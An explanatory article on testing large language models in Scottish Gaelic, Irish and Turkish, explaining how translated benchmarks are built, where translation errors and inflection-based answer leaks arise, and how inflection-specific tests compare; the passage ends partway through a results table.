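# Testing large language models in low-resource and highly inflected languages: the limits of translated benchmarks

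## The languages, and what a translation-based test is

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on these models, and they work in many more languages than their makers promise. *GaelEval* (Devine, Lamb and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for Scottish Gaelic, notes that in February 2026 OpenAI listed 59 supported languages for ChatGPT, none of them Celtic, although ChatGPT could read and write every Celtic language. Such a list doesn't show how good its Gaelic or Irish is, so people have to test it. For most languages other than English, the available tests are either English tests in translation or tests of translating. Some of the researchers who work on Scottish Gaelic, Irish and Turkish have come to distrust both kinds. Understanding their reasons requires a little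 grammar and a few testing terms.

### Scores, guessing and human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers, so that anyone can compare different models on the same test. In *MUKAYESE*, a collection of benchmarks for Turkish, Safaya, Kurtuluş and colleagues (2022) count baselines as a third component. Baselines are results from a few reference systems, which new scores can be compared with.

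Many benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions and measure accuracy, the percentage of questions the model gets right. Researchers usually get a model's answers in one of two ways. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, they can compute the probability it gives each option and take the most probable as its answer. Er, Kesen and colleagues (2025) do this in *CETVEL*, a newer Turkish suite. If a company offers the model only as an online service, researchers send it the question and a program checks the reply against the correct option. Devine and colleagues gave no credit for a right answer in the wrong format.

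An accuracy figure means little without the chance level, the score that blind guessing would earn on average. It is 25% with four options and 50% with two. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at the rest, its expected score with *n* options per question is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*. A score of 60% then corresponds to knowing about 47% of the answers on four-option questions, but only 20% on two-option questions. Luck also matters when a test is short. On 120 four-option questions, a guesser gets 30 right on average, but about one guesser in twenty will get fewer than 21 or more than 39, so a score of 30% is weak evidence that the model knows anything.

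The human baseline is the score that speakers of the language get on the same test, and it is rarely 100%. Thirty fluent Gaelic speakers averaged 78.1% on the grammar questions in GaelEval. Three native Irish speakers averaged 90.1% on *Irish-BLiMP* (McGiff, Tran and colleagues, 2025), a set of sentence pairs written to test Irish grammar. A model that scored 80% would be above the speakers' average on the Gaelic test but well below it on the Irish one. Few benchmarks for smaller languages include a human baseline, as Devine and colleagues complain.

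### Little text, or many word forms

Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little digital text and few tools for training and testing models, but they define the term differently. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a survey of research papers that use the term, found that even papers relying on the amount of data differed on which kind had to be missing. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the report on a large machine translation project, counted a language as low-resource if it had fewer than a million publicly available pairs of translated sentences, which applied to 150 of its roughly 200 languages. Another common measure, drawn up by Joshi and colleagues in 2020, sorts languages into classes from 0 to 5 based on the labelled and unlabelled text on the web. *SIB-200* (Adelani, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a test in 205 languages and dialects, treats classes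 0 to 2 as low-resource, including Scottish Gaelic in class 0 and Irish in class 2.

The number of speakers is a poor guide to whether a language is low-resource. *Enhancing Neural Machine Translation of Low-Resource Languages* (2024) classes both Irish and Marathi as low-resource, though Marathi has over 83 million speakers. The count for Irish also depends on who qualifies as a speaker. In the 2022 census, 1.87 million people in the Republic of Ireland, 40.4% of the population, said they could speak it to some degree, while *FLEURS* (2022), a set of speech recordings in 102 languages, puts the number of speakers at 0.2 million. Devine and colleagues found in February 2026 that Gaelic ranked 104th among languages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

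Turkish, by contrast, has about 75 million native speakers, according to *Resources for Turkish Dependency Parsing* (Türk, Atmaca and colleagues, 2021), and a national corpus of 50 million words. Safaya and colleagues easily assembled another 67 million words from the Turkish Wikipedia and 64 million from newspapers. They call the language under-researched rather than under-resourced because the text exists but few groups work on it, and in 2022 it lacked organised benchmarks.

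Turkish, Gaelic and Irish are all morphologically rich, meaning that they express much of their grammar by changing the form of words. Changes that mark case, number, tense, person or the like are called inflection. An English noun has few inflected forms (*cat*, *cats*, *cat's*), while a Turkish noun can have more than 100, and a Turkish verb even more. The more forms a word has, the less often each one appears in the same amount of text, so a model's training data may contain the dictionary form, or lemma, thousands of times and a particular surface form hardly ever. The shortage of text in Gaelic and Irish makes this worse.

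### Gaelic and Irish: the front of the word

Both Celtic languages put the verb first. In Irish, "Liam will speak tomorrow" is *Labhróidh Liam amárach*, word for word "will-speak Liam tomorrow". The English order, *Liam labhróidh amárach*, is ungrammatical.

They also change the beginnings of words. Linguists call this initial mutation, and it can carry meaning by itself: in Irish *a chat* is "his cat", *a cat* is "her cat" and *a gcat* is "their cat". The change in *chat*, which writers show by adding an *h*, is lenition. The change in *gcat*, where a new consonant goes in front of the old one, is eclipsis. More often a mutation follows automatically from the grammar around the word, and the rules have conditions. McGiff and colleagues give the pair *cailín bocht*, "poor girl", and the incorrect *cailín bhocht*. The adjective stays unmutated because *cailín* is grammatically masculine, even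 though it means "girl". Another of their pairs uses the phrase *ar an*, "on the", which causes eclipsis in the noun after it. But *l* has no eclipsed form, so "on the lamp" is *ar an lampa*, and anyone who applied the rule mechanically would incorrectly write *ar an nlampa*.

Mutation works together with gender and case, the marking of a noun's role in the sentence. One question in GaelEval shows all of this at once. The sentence is *Chunnaic Màiri ___*, "Mary saw ___" (literally "saw Mary ___"), and the missing words are "the blood". The noun is *fuil*, which is feminine, and the options are:

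- *am fuil*
- *an fhuil*
- *am fhuil*
- *na fala*

The second option is correct. A feminine noun in this position takes the article *an*, which lenites the noun. The first option has the form for a masculine noun, the third combines the masculine article with the feminine mutation, and the fourth is the genitive, "of the blood". A person who knew only that *fuil* means "blood" could not tell which option is right.

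### Turkish: the end of the word

Turkish builds words by adding suffixes to a root, often several in a row. Başar, Padovani and colleagues (2025), in *TurBLiMP*, a set of paired Turkish sentences for testing grammar, explain the system with *Elif'in Gaye'yi sevdiğini biliyorum*, "I know that Elif likes Gaye". It takes four words:

| Word | Parts | What the parts contribute |
|---|---|---|
| *Elif'in* | Elif-in | Elif + genitive: "Elif's" |
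| *Gaye'yi* | Gaye-yi | Gaye + accusative: the person liked |
| *sevdiğini* | sev-diğ-in-i | like + suffix that makes the verb a noun + "her" + accusative: the thing known |
| *biliyorum* | bil-iyor-um | know + ongoing action + "I" |

The Turkish sentence has no separate words for "I" and "that". The ending *-um* means "I". Where English uses "that" to put one clause inside another, Turkish turns the inner verb into a noun and gives it a case ending, so the literal meaning is something like "I know Elif's liking of Gaye". The *-in* on *sevdiğini* has to agree with the genitive on *Elif*, and the final *-i* marks the liking as the object of "know".

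Turkish word order is flexible because endings show who did what. *Fatma Ahmet'i gördü* means "Fatma saw Ahmet", with *-i* marking Ahmet as the one seen, and all six orders of the three words are grammatical. The orders differ in emphasis and frequency. Türk and colleagues cite Slobin and Bever's 1982 count of 500 spontaneous utterances, in which 48% had the order subject-object-verb, 25% subject-verb-object, 13% object-verb-subject, and under 1% verb-object-subject. English words can't be reordered this way, since "Ahmet saw Fatma" describes a different event.

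Short words can be as hard to analyze as long ones. Safaya and colleagues give the example of *masalı*, which has three analyses. It can be *masal*, "story", with either the accusative ending, as in "she read the story", or a possessive ending, "his story". It can also be *masa*, "table", with the suffix *-lı*, meaning "with tables". Only the rest of the sentence shows which is meant. Türk and colleagues list eight analyses of *alın*, with meanings from "forehead" to "please take it".

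### Two kinds of translation-based test

People use "translation-based" for two different kinds of test. In a translation task, the model translates a text, and a program compares its output with a human reference translation. In a translated benchmark, the model answers questions that a person or a machine has already translated into the language of the test, nearly always from English.

The best-known translation task is FLORES-200. It contains 3,001 sentences, averaging about 21 words, from 842 Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage articles, according to the *Dataset Card for Flores 200* on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets and models. Professional translators translated the sentences into about 200 languages, including Gaelic, Irish and Turkish. They worked from English for most languages and from Spanish, French, Russian or Arabic for several. A typical item is a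 news sentence about Stanford scientists who have invented a cheap printable chip for sorting cells. The model might have to translate it into Gaelic, or translate the Gaelic version into English, and the score measures how much of the wording overlaps with the reference text. The makers have published 2,009 sentences and withheld the other 992.

SIB-200 is a translated benchmark that uses those same sentences to test whether a model can name a sentence's topic. Four native speakers of English sorted the 2,009 public sentences by topic. Their agreement was moderate (0.44 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement). For a sentence on the heart as the main organ of the circulatory system, two chose science and two chose health. After dropping small or confusing categories, Adelani and colleagues kept 1,004 sentences under seven topics, from travel to politics. They applied the English labels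 to the other 204 languages, and no speakers of those languages labelled the sentences again. Because the topics are uneven in size, a model that always answered "science/technology" would get 25% of the test sentences right, compared with about 14% for random guessing among the seven topics.

In 2023 GPT-4 scored 76.6% on the English sentences, 71.4% on the Irish and 61.5% on the Gaelic. Adelani and colleagues also trained a small neural network on 701 labelled Gaelic sentences. It had no prior training on any language, and its only input was short word sequences or fragments of words, but it reached 59.2%. So a model can get a good part of this test right by recognising telltale words.

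The main benchmark with translated questions for Gaelic is BritEval, which Devine and colleagues describe as three major English benchmarks translated into four languages of Britain and Ireland. It comes from BritLLM, a project led from University College London. Hugging Face lists BritLLM test sets, dated June 2024, that fit that description. They are Irish, Scottish Gaelic, Scots and Welsh versions of ARC, PIQA and TruthfulQA. ARC consists of school science questions. In PIQA, the model picks the more sensible of two ways to reach a practical goal. TruthfulQA contains questions to which many people would give a popular but false answer. The Gaelic ARC has about 7,560 items and the Gaelic TruthfulQA has 745. The Irish versions are slightly larger.

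Turkish has more of these tests. Global MMLU includes Turkish. It extends MMLU, a large English collection of exam-style questions on subjects from law to mathematics, to other languages, mostly by translation. Er and colleagues list further benchmarks made by machine-translating ARC, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. Professional translators made the Turkish version of Belebele, a set of 900 reading-comprehension questions that exists in 122 languages. Irish has an unofficial version of Belebele on Hugging Face, whose makers machine-translated the test and had native speakers verify the result.

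| Test | What the model has to do | Gaelic | Irish | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES-200 | Translate a sentence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SIB-200 | Name the topic of a sentence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BritEval | Answer science, common-sense and misconception questions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Global MMLU | Answer exam-style questions | No | No | Yes |
| Turkish ARC, TruthfulQA, GSM8K | Answer science and misconception questions, solve arithmetic problems | No | No | Yes |
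| Belebele | Answer questions about a short passage | No | Unofficial version | Yes |

### The critics' claim

Devine and colleagues call both FLORES-200 and BritEval "surface-level", and doubt that either can distinguish a model that really knows Gaelic from one "merely performing a high-dimensional translation of English concepts". They write that benchmarks that rely on translating or adapting English material under-represent "language-specific morphosyntax, culturally grounded knowledge, and idiomatic usages that resist direct translation". Morphosyntax is the set of rules that tie word forms to sentence structure, such as agreement and case.

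They say translation-based evaluation is "unlikely to capture" the fine contrasts between inflected forms that separate "structural competence from superficial word recognition". The four versions of "the blood" differ in this way.

Their example of idiom is the colour of grass. In Gaelic, grass is *gorm*, which a dictionary gives as "blue", and not *uaine*, "green". Somebody translating word by word from English would choose *uaine*, which Gaelic speakers would understand but not say themselves.

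They use "culturally grounded knowledge" to mean what a community knows about its own history, places and customs, which questions written for English speakers need not cover. They fear that models dominated by English will bring an "Anglocentric lens" to everything else. Er and colleagues make the same complaint about Turkish, arguing that machine-translated benchmarks "tend to reflect Western cultural biases".

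## How English tests are translated, and where errors enter

To make a translated benchmark, researchers choose an English test, have a program or a person translate its questions and answer options, check and correct some of the translations, and publish the files. A mistake at any of these steps can change the meaning of a question. Translating into languages such as Turkish and Irish carries an extra risk, because a noun often has to change form to fit its sentence.

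### The English test and the translator

Researchers usually pick an English test that model developers already report, so that they can compare a model's score in the new language with its score on the same questions in English. MMLU, ARC, GSM8K, TruthfulQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande come up repeatedly. In HellaSwag, the model reads the start of a short description and picks the most sensible of four ways to continue it. In WinoGrande, it fills a blank with one of two nouns. One item describes a door that opened louder than a window because "the ___ had less grease on its hinges", and the model chooses between *door* and *window*.

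Errors in an English test carry over into its translations unless someone catches them. In *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025) translated the 1,767 test items of WinoGrande into Estonian by hand and found 89 that were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) reworded 22 of the 250 English questions behind MGSM, a multilingual version of GSM8K.

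Most large projects translate their tests by machine. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025), in *Global MMLU*, started with Google Translate for all 41 languages other than English, citing earlier comparisons in which it beat ChatGPT and GPT-4 on low-resource languages. EU20, a suite of five English tests in 20 of the EU's official languages, was translated with DeepL, and Okapi, an older collection, with ChatGPT. Of the 27 datasets in TabiBench, the suite of Turkish tests in *TabiBERT* (2025), 15 are machine translations and two are human translations. Its makers concede that machine translation can miss idiom and cultural context, but they consider the risk small for technical and formal text, and they had few good Turkish datasets to use instead.

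Professional translators also make mistakes. They produced the translations in the original MGSM, and Peter and colleagues found that in the German version "every second glass" had become "each additional glass", an orange that cost "5 less" than a watermelon cost "5 times less", and a Tuesday had become a Thursday. Most models inferred the intended meaning of the Tuesday question and still answered it correctly.

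Even a correct translation can make a test item's original answer wrong. *Resources for Turkish Natural Language Processing* (2022), a critical survey, warns of this problem in tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Turkish has a single pronoun, *o*, for "he", "she" and "it". In English, "She is a doctor" doesn't follow from "He is a doctor". In Turkish both sentences are *O bir doktor*, so the correct answer changes from no to yes.

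### Options in the wrong form

A test item has several parts: the question, the options and a record of which option is correct. The simplest way to keep these parts in order is to translate each one separately, but then the program translates the options without the sentence they have to complete. Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026), in *Recovered in Translation*, trace grammatical errors in the Ukrainian version of Global MMLU to this practice.

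English mostly hides the problem, since "cat" has the same form whether the cat is looking or somebody is looking at it. The Turkish verb *bakmak*, "to look at", requires its object to be in the dative, a case that often corresponds to English "to". The dative of *kedi*, "cat", is *kediye*, and the dative of *köpek*, "dog", is *köpeğe*, where the final *k* also softens to *ğ*. Suppose the English item is "Ali is looking at the ___", with the options *cat* and *dog*, and some earlier sentence settles which animal it is. Translated alone, the options arrive in their dictionary forms. Several things can then happen, depending on how much somebody has repaired:

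| Turkish sentence | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Ali ___ bakıyor* | *kediye*, *köpeğe* | Both fit, so the meaning decides |
| *Ali ___ bakıyor* | *kedi*, *köpek* | Neither gives "Ali is looking at" the animal |
| *Ali ___ bakıyor* | *kediye*, *köpek* | Only "cat" fits, so the grammar decides |
| *Ali ___ye bakıyor* | *kedi*, *köpek* | The ending *-ye* fits only "cat" |

With two dictionary forms, the model has to choose between two ungrammatical sentences. It may still work out which animal the item means, but a program that compares the probabilities of the options also measures how odd each one looks, which is irrelevant to the question. In the last two rows, a model can choose "cat" from the suffix alone, without reading the earlier sentence. Its knowledge of Turkish then raises its score if "cat" is the right answer and lowers it if "dog" is.

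The same thing can happen at the start of an Irish word. After *ar an* ("on the"), *bord* ("table") must become *mbord*, but *lampa* ("lamp") doesn't change. If the options are the dictionary forms *bord* and *lampa*, only *lampa* is grammatical.

Researchers have found such items in published tests and in trial translations. Estonian has 14 cases, but when Ojastu and colleagues had GPT-4o translate WinoGrande with a short prompt, it usually put the options in the nominative, the dictionary form, whatever case the sentence required. In another item, a girl ate fewer beans than meat because one of them made her full. The machine translation used a singular verb, and Estonian verbs agree with their subject in number, so only "meat" could fill the blank. The human translators reworded the clause as "she became full from the ___", which works with either noun.

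Yukhymenko and colleagues found a similar leak through gender in the Ukrainian part of MuBench, a largely machine-translated collection in 61 languages. In the English version of one item, people worry that wine will ruin a bed and a blanket, but one is not ruined. The Ukrainian verb had a neuter ending, which revealed the answer because "bed" is neuter and "blanket" is feminine. Their own version lists all the possible endings after the verb stem, so the verb fits either noun.

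Translating a question and its options together avoids some of the errors of translating them separately, but it can damage the item's structure. The EU20 method joins the question and options into one string with markers between them, instructs DeepL to leave the markers unchanged, and splits the translation afterwards. In HellaSwag, where the options are sentence fragments, DeepL sometimes returned nothing for an option. Of the 10,042 English items, 327 (3.3%) had an empty option in at least one language.

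### Checking the output

That count comes from *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, an audit of the whole suite by Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026). They first checked the files for missing fields, missing items and items in the wrong place. Besides the empty options, they found a mistake with the solved examples that a model is often shown before the real question. EU20's examples for HellaSwag came from the test items, so a model could occasionally see the answer to a question before being asked it. They calculate that this could raise a score by at most 0.08 percentage points. They repaired the defective entries and released a cleaned version.

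Two automatic methods measured the quality of the translations. The first, COMET, is a neural network that rates a translation between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the original, and with a human translation if there is one. The second used three language models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Large, to mark faulty stretches of text and label each one as an error of meaning, style or some other kind. An error counted only if at least two models reported an error of that type in the same item.

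| Test in EU20 | Median COMET score, lowest to highest language | Items judged free of errors |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.97–0.98 | 72.6% |
| MMLU | 0.83–0.94 | 66.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.79–0.92 | 65.2% |
| GSM8K | 0.80–0.90 | 56.7% |
| HellaSwag | 0.42–0.65 | 19.3% |

Most errors were in meaning, and the judges rated most of those as serious. The test affected scores more than the language did, although German, Danish and Swedish (medians of 0.87 to 0.88 across the tests) scored higher than Estonian and Greek (0.77) or Latvian (0.75). Longer items got lower scores.

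The models' individual judgements are much less reliable than the overall pattern. A follow-up by Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, compared the models' error marks with those of professional linguists on 225 EU20 items, 25 in each of nine languages. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the three judges from the audit scored 0.15, 0.13 and 0.23, and the newer GPT-5.2 scored 0.55. Part of the disagreement is about where an error begins and ends, but part is about what counts as an error.

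These methods can also miss an option that is translated correctly but doesn't fit the blank. COMET rates a translation against its source, and *kedi* is a good translation of "cat". The checker has to put the word in the blank to see that it doesn't fit.

Human translators and editors are expensive, and projects seldom use them for every item. In Global MMLU, 14 languages, not including Turkish, have professional translations or edits, 11 have contributions from volunteers, and 16 have only machine translation. Professional editors changed 789 items per language, or 38.5% of the subset reserved for editing, while volunteers changed 362 (17.7%). Singh and colleagues think this difference probably reflects how much time each group had, rather than better machine translation in the volunteers' languages.

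Peter and colleagues at Google tried a cheaper method with MGSM. When most strong models failed a translated question, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate it again and tested whether the models could now solve it. They also found that the scoring program had misread numbers in languages that format them differently, such as French, which doesn't write 2,000 with a comma. On the original test, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Reading French numbers properly recovered about 10 points, and correcting the questions another 8.4. English also rose by 2 points, leaving a gap of 1.2 points, or three questions. More than half of the original gap therefore came from misread numbers, not translation. The repaired test may slightly overstate the models' ability, because the team kept retranslating or rewording a question until models could answer it.

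### What translation errors cost

Finding errors doesn't show how much they matter, since a model may answer correctly despite a clumsy phrase. The follow-up by Thellmann and colleagues, published at the ACL conference, is the most careful attempt to measure the effect of these errors. They took 651 translated items from the EU20 versions of MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, counting the same question in two languages as two items, and collected 4,993 answers from eight models. For every answer, they knew whether the same model had answered the English original correctly.

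They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of a correct answer depends on several things at once:

Pr(correct) = σ(β<sub>T</sub>·T + β<sub>S</sub>·S + β<sub>E</sub>·E + C)

Here T is 1 if the translation contains at least one error, S is 1 if the English original is faulty, and E is 1 if the model answered the English version correctly. C adjusts for the language, the test and the model, and σ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Separating T from S matters because a translation can repeat an error in the English. One English ARC question has "terrestrial plants" where it should have "planets", and the German version also says plants. In the Danish version of another ARC question, the translator introduced an error by asking about a shorter stopping time instead of a shorter stopping distance.

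The success rate was 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points lower on translations with an error, depending on which language model had marked the errors. Among items that the model had solved in English, it was 6.1 to 10.7 points lower. Faults in the English questions were associated with a loss of about 3.5 points in the full analysis, but the uncertainty range generally included zero. This loss is smaller partly because a faulty English question tends to make the model fail in English as well, which E already accounts for.

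GPT-5.2 found an error behind 63% of the answers, and its estimate of the loss per faulty item was 6.76 points. Multiplying the two gives an overall loss of about 4.3 points from translation errors. That is enough to change what someone concludes about a model's Estonian, but the errors hurt all eight models about equally and left their order almost unchanged. (Whether translated tests rank models as native ones do is a separate question, which Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, investigate for Nordic and Baltic languages.)

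The 4.3-point estimate is a correlation, and question length may account for some of it. Long questions have more translation errors, and they may also be harder to answer in any language other than English. The marks come from models that agree only partly with human linguists. All the translations came from DeepL, so a better or worse translator would give a different figure.

### Better pipelines

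In February 2026, Yukhymenko and colleagues published new translations of MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC and WinoGrande in eight languages: Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Slovak, Romanian, Lithuanian, Estonian, Turkish and Greek. Their method, meant to improve on earlier translations, translates each question and its options in the same prompt, which can include instructions about the target language's grammar.

It also uses several translations instead of one. In the version used for Turkish, a language model writes a number of candidates and then combines their best features into one. Another version, which takes more computation, has the model rank the candidates repeatedly, with each appearing once in every position on the list, and then correct the winner. Changing the order is meant to offset models' tendency to favour candidates for their place on the list, but it didn't fully remove this bias. In a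 test with five Ukrainian candidates, the one listed second still got the best average rank.

To check the result, the researchers gave four small and mid-sized open-weight models both the old and the new translations. On average the new versions raised scores by 3.4 points on WinoGrande, 2.4 on ARC, 1.6 on HellaSwag and 0.9 on MMLU. These are the Turkish scores, with MuBench as the old version of WinoGrande and Global MMLU as the old version of MMLU:

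| Model | WinoGrande, old → new | MMLU, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 57.1% → 63.5% | 58.1% → 58.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.4% → 58.3% | 43.7% → 44.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8% → 57.3% | 48.0% → 49.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.1% → 54.5% | 56.9% → 58.8% |

After correction for guessing between WinoGrande's two options, Gemma 3 12B's score rose from about 14% to 27%. The smallest Gemma initially scored little better than chance. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones would score higher on both versions.

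Yukhymenko and colleagues treat higher scores as evidence of better translation. They attribute the large gain on WinoGrande partly to removing leaks, but removing a leak that points to the right answer should make a test harder. The gain has to come from options that now fit their sentences, from correcting endings that pointed to the wrong noun, or from wording that models happen to find easy.

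### Translationese

Translated text differs from text originally written in the language, even when it contains no errors. Gellerstam named such text translationese in 1986. As *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) recounts, simple programs can tell translated from native text and can identify the source language. Machine translation in particular uses a narrower vocabulary and fewer word forms. A Turkish test in translationese would therefore contain less of the inflection that makes Turkish hard.

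If models learn mainly from English, English-like wording could make items easier for them. The cleanest test of this is *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which gave 25 open-weight models the same items in English, in a human translation and in a translation by a language model. The models had extra training to choose between options and report a probability for each. They scored higher on the machine translation than on the human one in all 23 combinations of test and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. On Belebele the average rose from 94.1% to 97.7%, close to the 98.8% for English. On XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 81.2% to 87.1%, against 91.2% in English. In Tamil the shortfall from English on Belebele shrank from 15.3 points to 6.2. The 14 languages in the study don't include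 Turkish, Irish or Gaelic.

Human translations contain errors of their own, so not all of that difference has to be translationese. Other comparisons also give smaller or opposite results:

- *mmPISA-bench* (2026), which covers 43 languages, compared questions that people had translated with machine versions of the same questions. Accuracy on the machine versions was no lower, and in several settings it was slightly higher.
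- *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026) looked for English cues that help models with translated Chinese questions. The gaps were small and depended on how the program read the answers.
- In Estonian, Ojastu and colleagues found that models did notably worse on machine-translated WinoGrande than on the human version. Up to 15.2% of the comparable items had lost their original meaning in the machine's hands. A longer prompt that spelled out the pitfalls helped only a little.

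The type of test probably explains much of the disagreement. A reader can answer a question about a passage even if the passage is a bit flat, so plain, English-like wording does no harm and may help. A WinoGrande item depends on a few words, so one wrong noun or ending spoils it. The Bulgarian results of Yukhymenko and colleagues fit this explanation. All four models scored higher on the automatic translations of ARC and HellaSwag than on earlier ones made with professional translators, but on WinoGrande they scored 0.7 to 3.5 points higher on the professional version.

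A model's training can also affect its score on a translated test. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) tested Greek versions of GSM8K. A general model scored 95.6% on human translations and 90.7% on machine ones. Three versions of it with extra training on Greek text did slightly better on the machine translations, because the same family of commercial models had produced both those translations and the training text. The extra training seemed to help by 0.6 points when the machine-translated items were included, but the original model was ahead by 1.1 points on the human translations alone.

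Translation errors lower scores and translationese can raise them, so a translated test may give a roughly accurate score only because the two effects cancel out. The risk of inflated scores is greatest for low-resource languages, where test makers are most likely to translate with a language model and to lack speakers who can check the result.

### What a repaired item tests

Better translation can fix many errors, including empty options, wrong weekdays, mistakes in the English originals, and word endings that give away the answer. A competent translator would give *Ali ___ bakıyor* the options *kediye* and *köpeğe*, whose endings both fit the verb, so the model would have to choose by meaning, as it does in English.

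But both options already have the ending that *bakmak* requires, so a model that doesn't know the verb takes the dative isn't penalized. Good translators do this deliberately, because WinoGrande tests common sense and an ending that gave away the answer would be a defect. The Ukrainian verb printed with all its endings is the extreme case, since the model never has to know which one is right. Adapting the content doesn't change this. Ojastu and colleagues moved one item from a desert with cactuses to an Estonian island with junipers, and it still tests common sense.

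To find out whether a model knows which case the Turkish verb *bakmak* ("to look") takes, a test writer has to offer it four forms of "cat" (*kediye*, *kediyi*, *kedide* and *kediden*) and ask which one belongs in the sentence. Translating an English question could not produce this item, because all four options would be "cat" in English.

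## Why inflection goes largely untested

To answer a translated question about a cat, a model needs to recognise *kedi* in any form and know something about cats. Critics of translated tests suspect that models can get through most of them by recognising lemmas.

### Answering from dictionary forms

A science question of the kind found in ARC might read in Turkish *Güneş'e en yakın gezegen hangisidir?* ("Which planet is closest to the Sun?"). Without its endings it becomes *Güneş en yakın gezegen hangi*, roughly "Sun most near planet which". No Turkish speaker would say this, but anyone who knew the five words and a little astronomy would still choose Mercury. A model could therefore answer correctly without having learned what the *-e* on *Güneş'e* does.

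Another problem is that translators keep the English answer key, so whatever makes one option right and the others wrong must already exist in English. Distinctions that English lacks can't decide the answer, unless a translator mistakenly leaves an ending that fits only one option. *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) reports that the words in TrGLUE, a set of Turkish language-understanding tests, have 2.25 meaningful parts on average and show 1,095 different combinations of grammatical features. Such figures describe the text a model reads, but the model may need very few of those features to answer.

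Turkish marks many distinctions that English does not. The verb for "suggest" requires the suffix *-mA* in its subordinate clause and the verb for "know" requires *-DIK*, where English uses "that" for both. In the past tense, *Ahmet Ali'yi gördü* and *Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş* both translate as "Ahmet saw Ali", but *gördü* suggests that the speaker witnessed it, and *görmüş* that the speaker heard about it or worked it out. A translator of an English question has to pick one of these forms, and the correct answer is the same either way.

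Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, tested how people and models use these two endings. They asked 75 native speakers to finish sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ..." and "According to the lady next door, the water ...". In both cases the speaker has the news second-hand, but the municipality is the more trustworthy source. Among the answers with either ending, the witnessed form (the *gördü* type) made up 68% after trustworthy sources and 52% after doubtful ones. Ten open-weight models, most of them given extra training in Turkish, completed similar sentences. Gemma 3 27B also used the witnessed form less after doubtful sources, 88.9% compared with 98.5%, but used it far more often than the speakers did. Another model moved the opposite way, and one never produced a usable answer. Trouble following the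 instructions may explain part of these results, since only 64.5% of even Gemma's answers had either ending. The models also weren't the strongest of early 2026. Still, the experiment tests a skill that Turkish speakers use daily and that an English test can't measure.

### Does reading require inflection?

Defenders of translated tests argue that a reading test like Belebele already covers inflection indirectly, because a reader has to understand a passage's word forms to understand the passage. This is sometimes true. In Turkish, *Fatma Ahmet'i gördü* means "Fatma saw Ahmet", while *Fatma'yı Ahmet gördü* means "Ahmet saw Fatma". The lemmas and their order are the same, and only the position of the accusative ending shows who saw whom. In Irish, only the mutation of the first consonant distinguishes *a chat* ("his cat") from *a cat* ("her cat").

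Most questions offer clues besides the endings, however. A translator who met "Ahmet saw Fatma" in an English passage would probably write *Ahmet Fatma'yı gördü*, which follows the most common Turkish word order, and a model could guess who saw whom from the order alone. The answer options can also give clues. *Hangi kuş uçar?* means "Which bird flies?" and *Hangi kuş uçmaz?* means "Which bird doesn't fly?", so the suffix reverses the question. But if the options are a sparrow, an eagle, a gull and a penguin, only the negative question has a single answer, and a model that ignored the suffix could still pick the penguin as the odd one out. An item tests inflection only when an ending is the sole clue to the answer and one of the wrong options matches the misreading.

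The most direct way to measure how much a translated reading test depends on word endings would be to strip them and see how far scores fell. Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026), in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, did something close to this with mBERT and XLM-R, two older multilingual models that predict a hidden word in a sentence. They replaced every word with its lemma and asked for the lemma of the hidden word. XLM-R's accuracy fell from 33.8% to 15.0% in German and from 29.3% to 12.6% in Russian. It fell less in English, which has fewer endings to lose, from 30.3% to 21.8%, and did not fall in Chinese, which has almost none. Shuffling the words lowered accuracy much further, to 2.5% or less in every language. The Turkish scores were too low to interpret even before the text was changed.

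So these models do use inflection. Li and Subramani reached a compatible result in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, which examined 25 models, up to Qwen2.5-7B, in six languages. A simple classifier could recover a word's inflectional features from a model's activations at every layer, which is evidence against any claim that models represent only lemmas. Multiple-choice questions may still not require this information, and predicting a missing word requires much closer use of context than choosing among four answers. Text made of lemmas is also unlike anything in the models' training data, which could explain some of the fall.

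*MORFES* (Perros, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2026) tests Greek inflection with 500 items about the forms of nouns, adjectives and verbs. Most of the words are rarer ones, so that a model can't rely on having seen the form before. Each item has one version in which the model chooses among four forms and another in which it writes the form itself, with the accent in the right place. Half the items require a whole set of forms, such as all six persons of a verb in one tense, and earn credit only if every form is right. The same models also took the Greek version of Belebele, a reading test, so their reading and inflection can be compared.

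| Model | Reading (Greek Belebele) | Choosing the form | Writing the form or forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophea-Genesis-1 | 93.3% | 91.2% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.3% | 64.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 91.8% | 81.8% | 63.0% |
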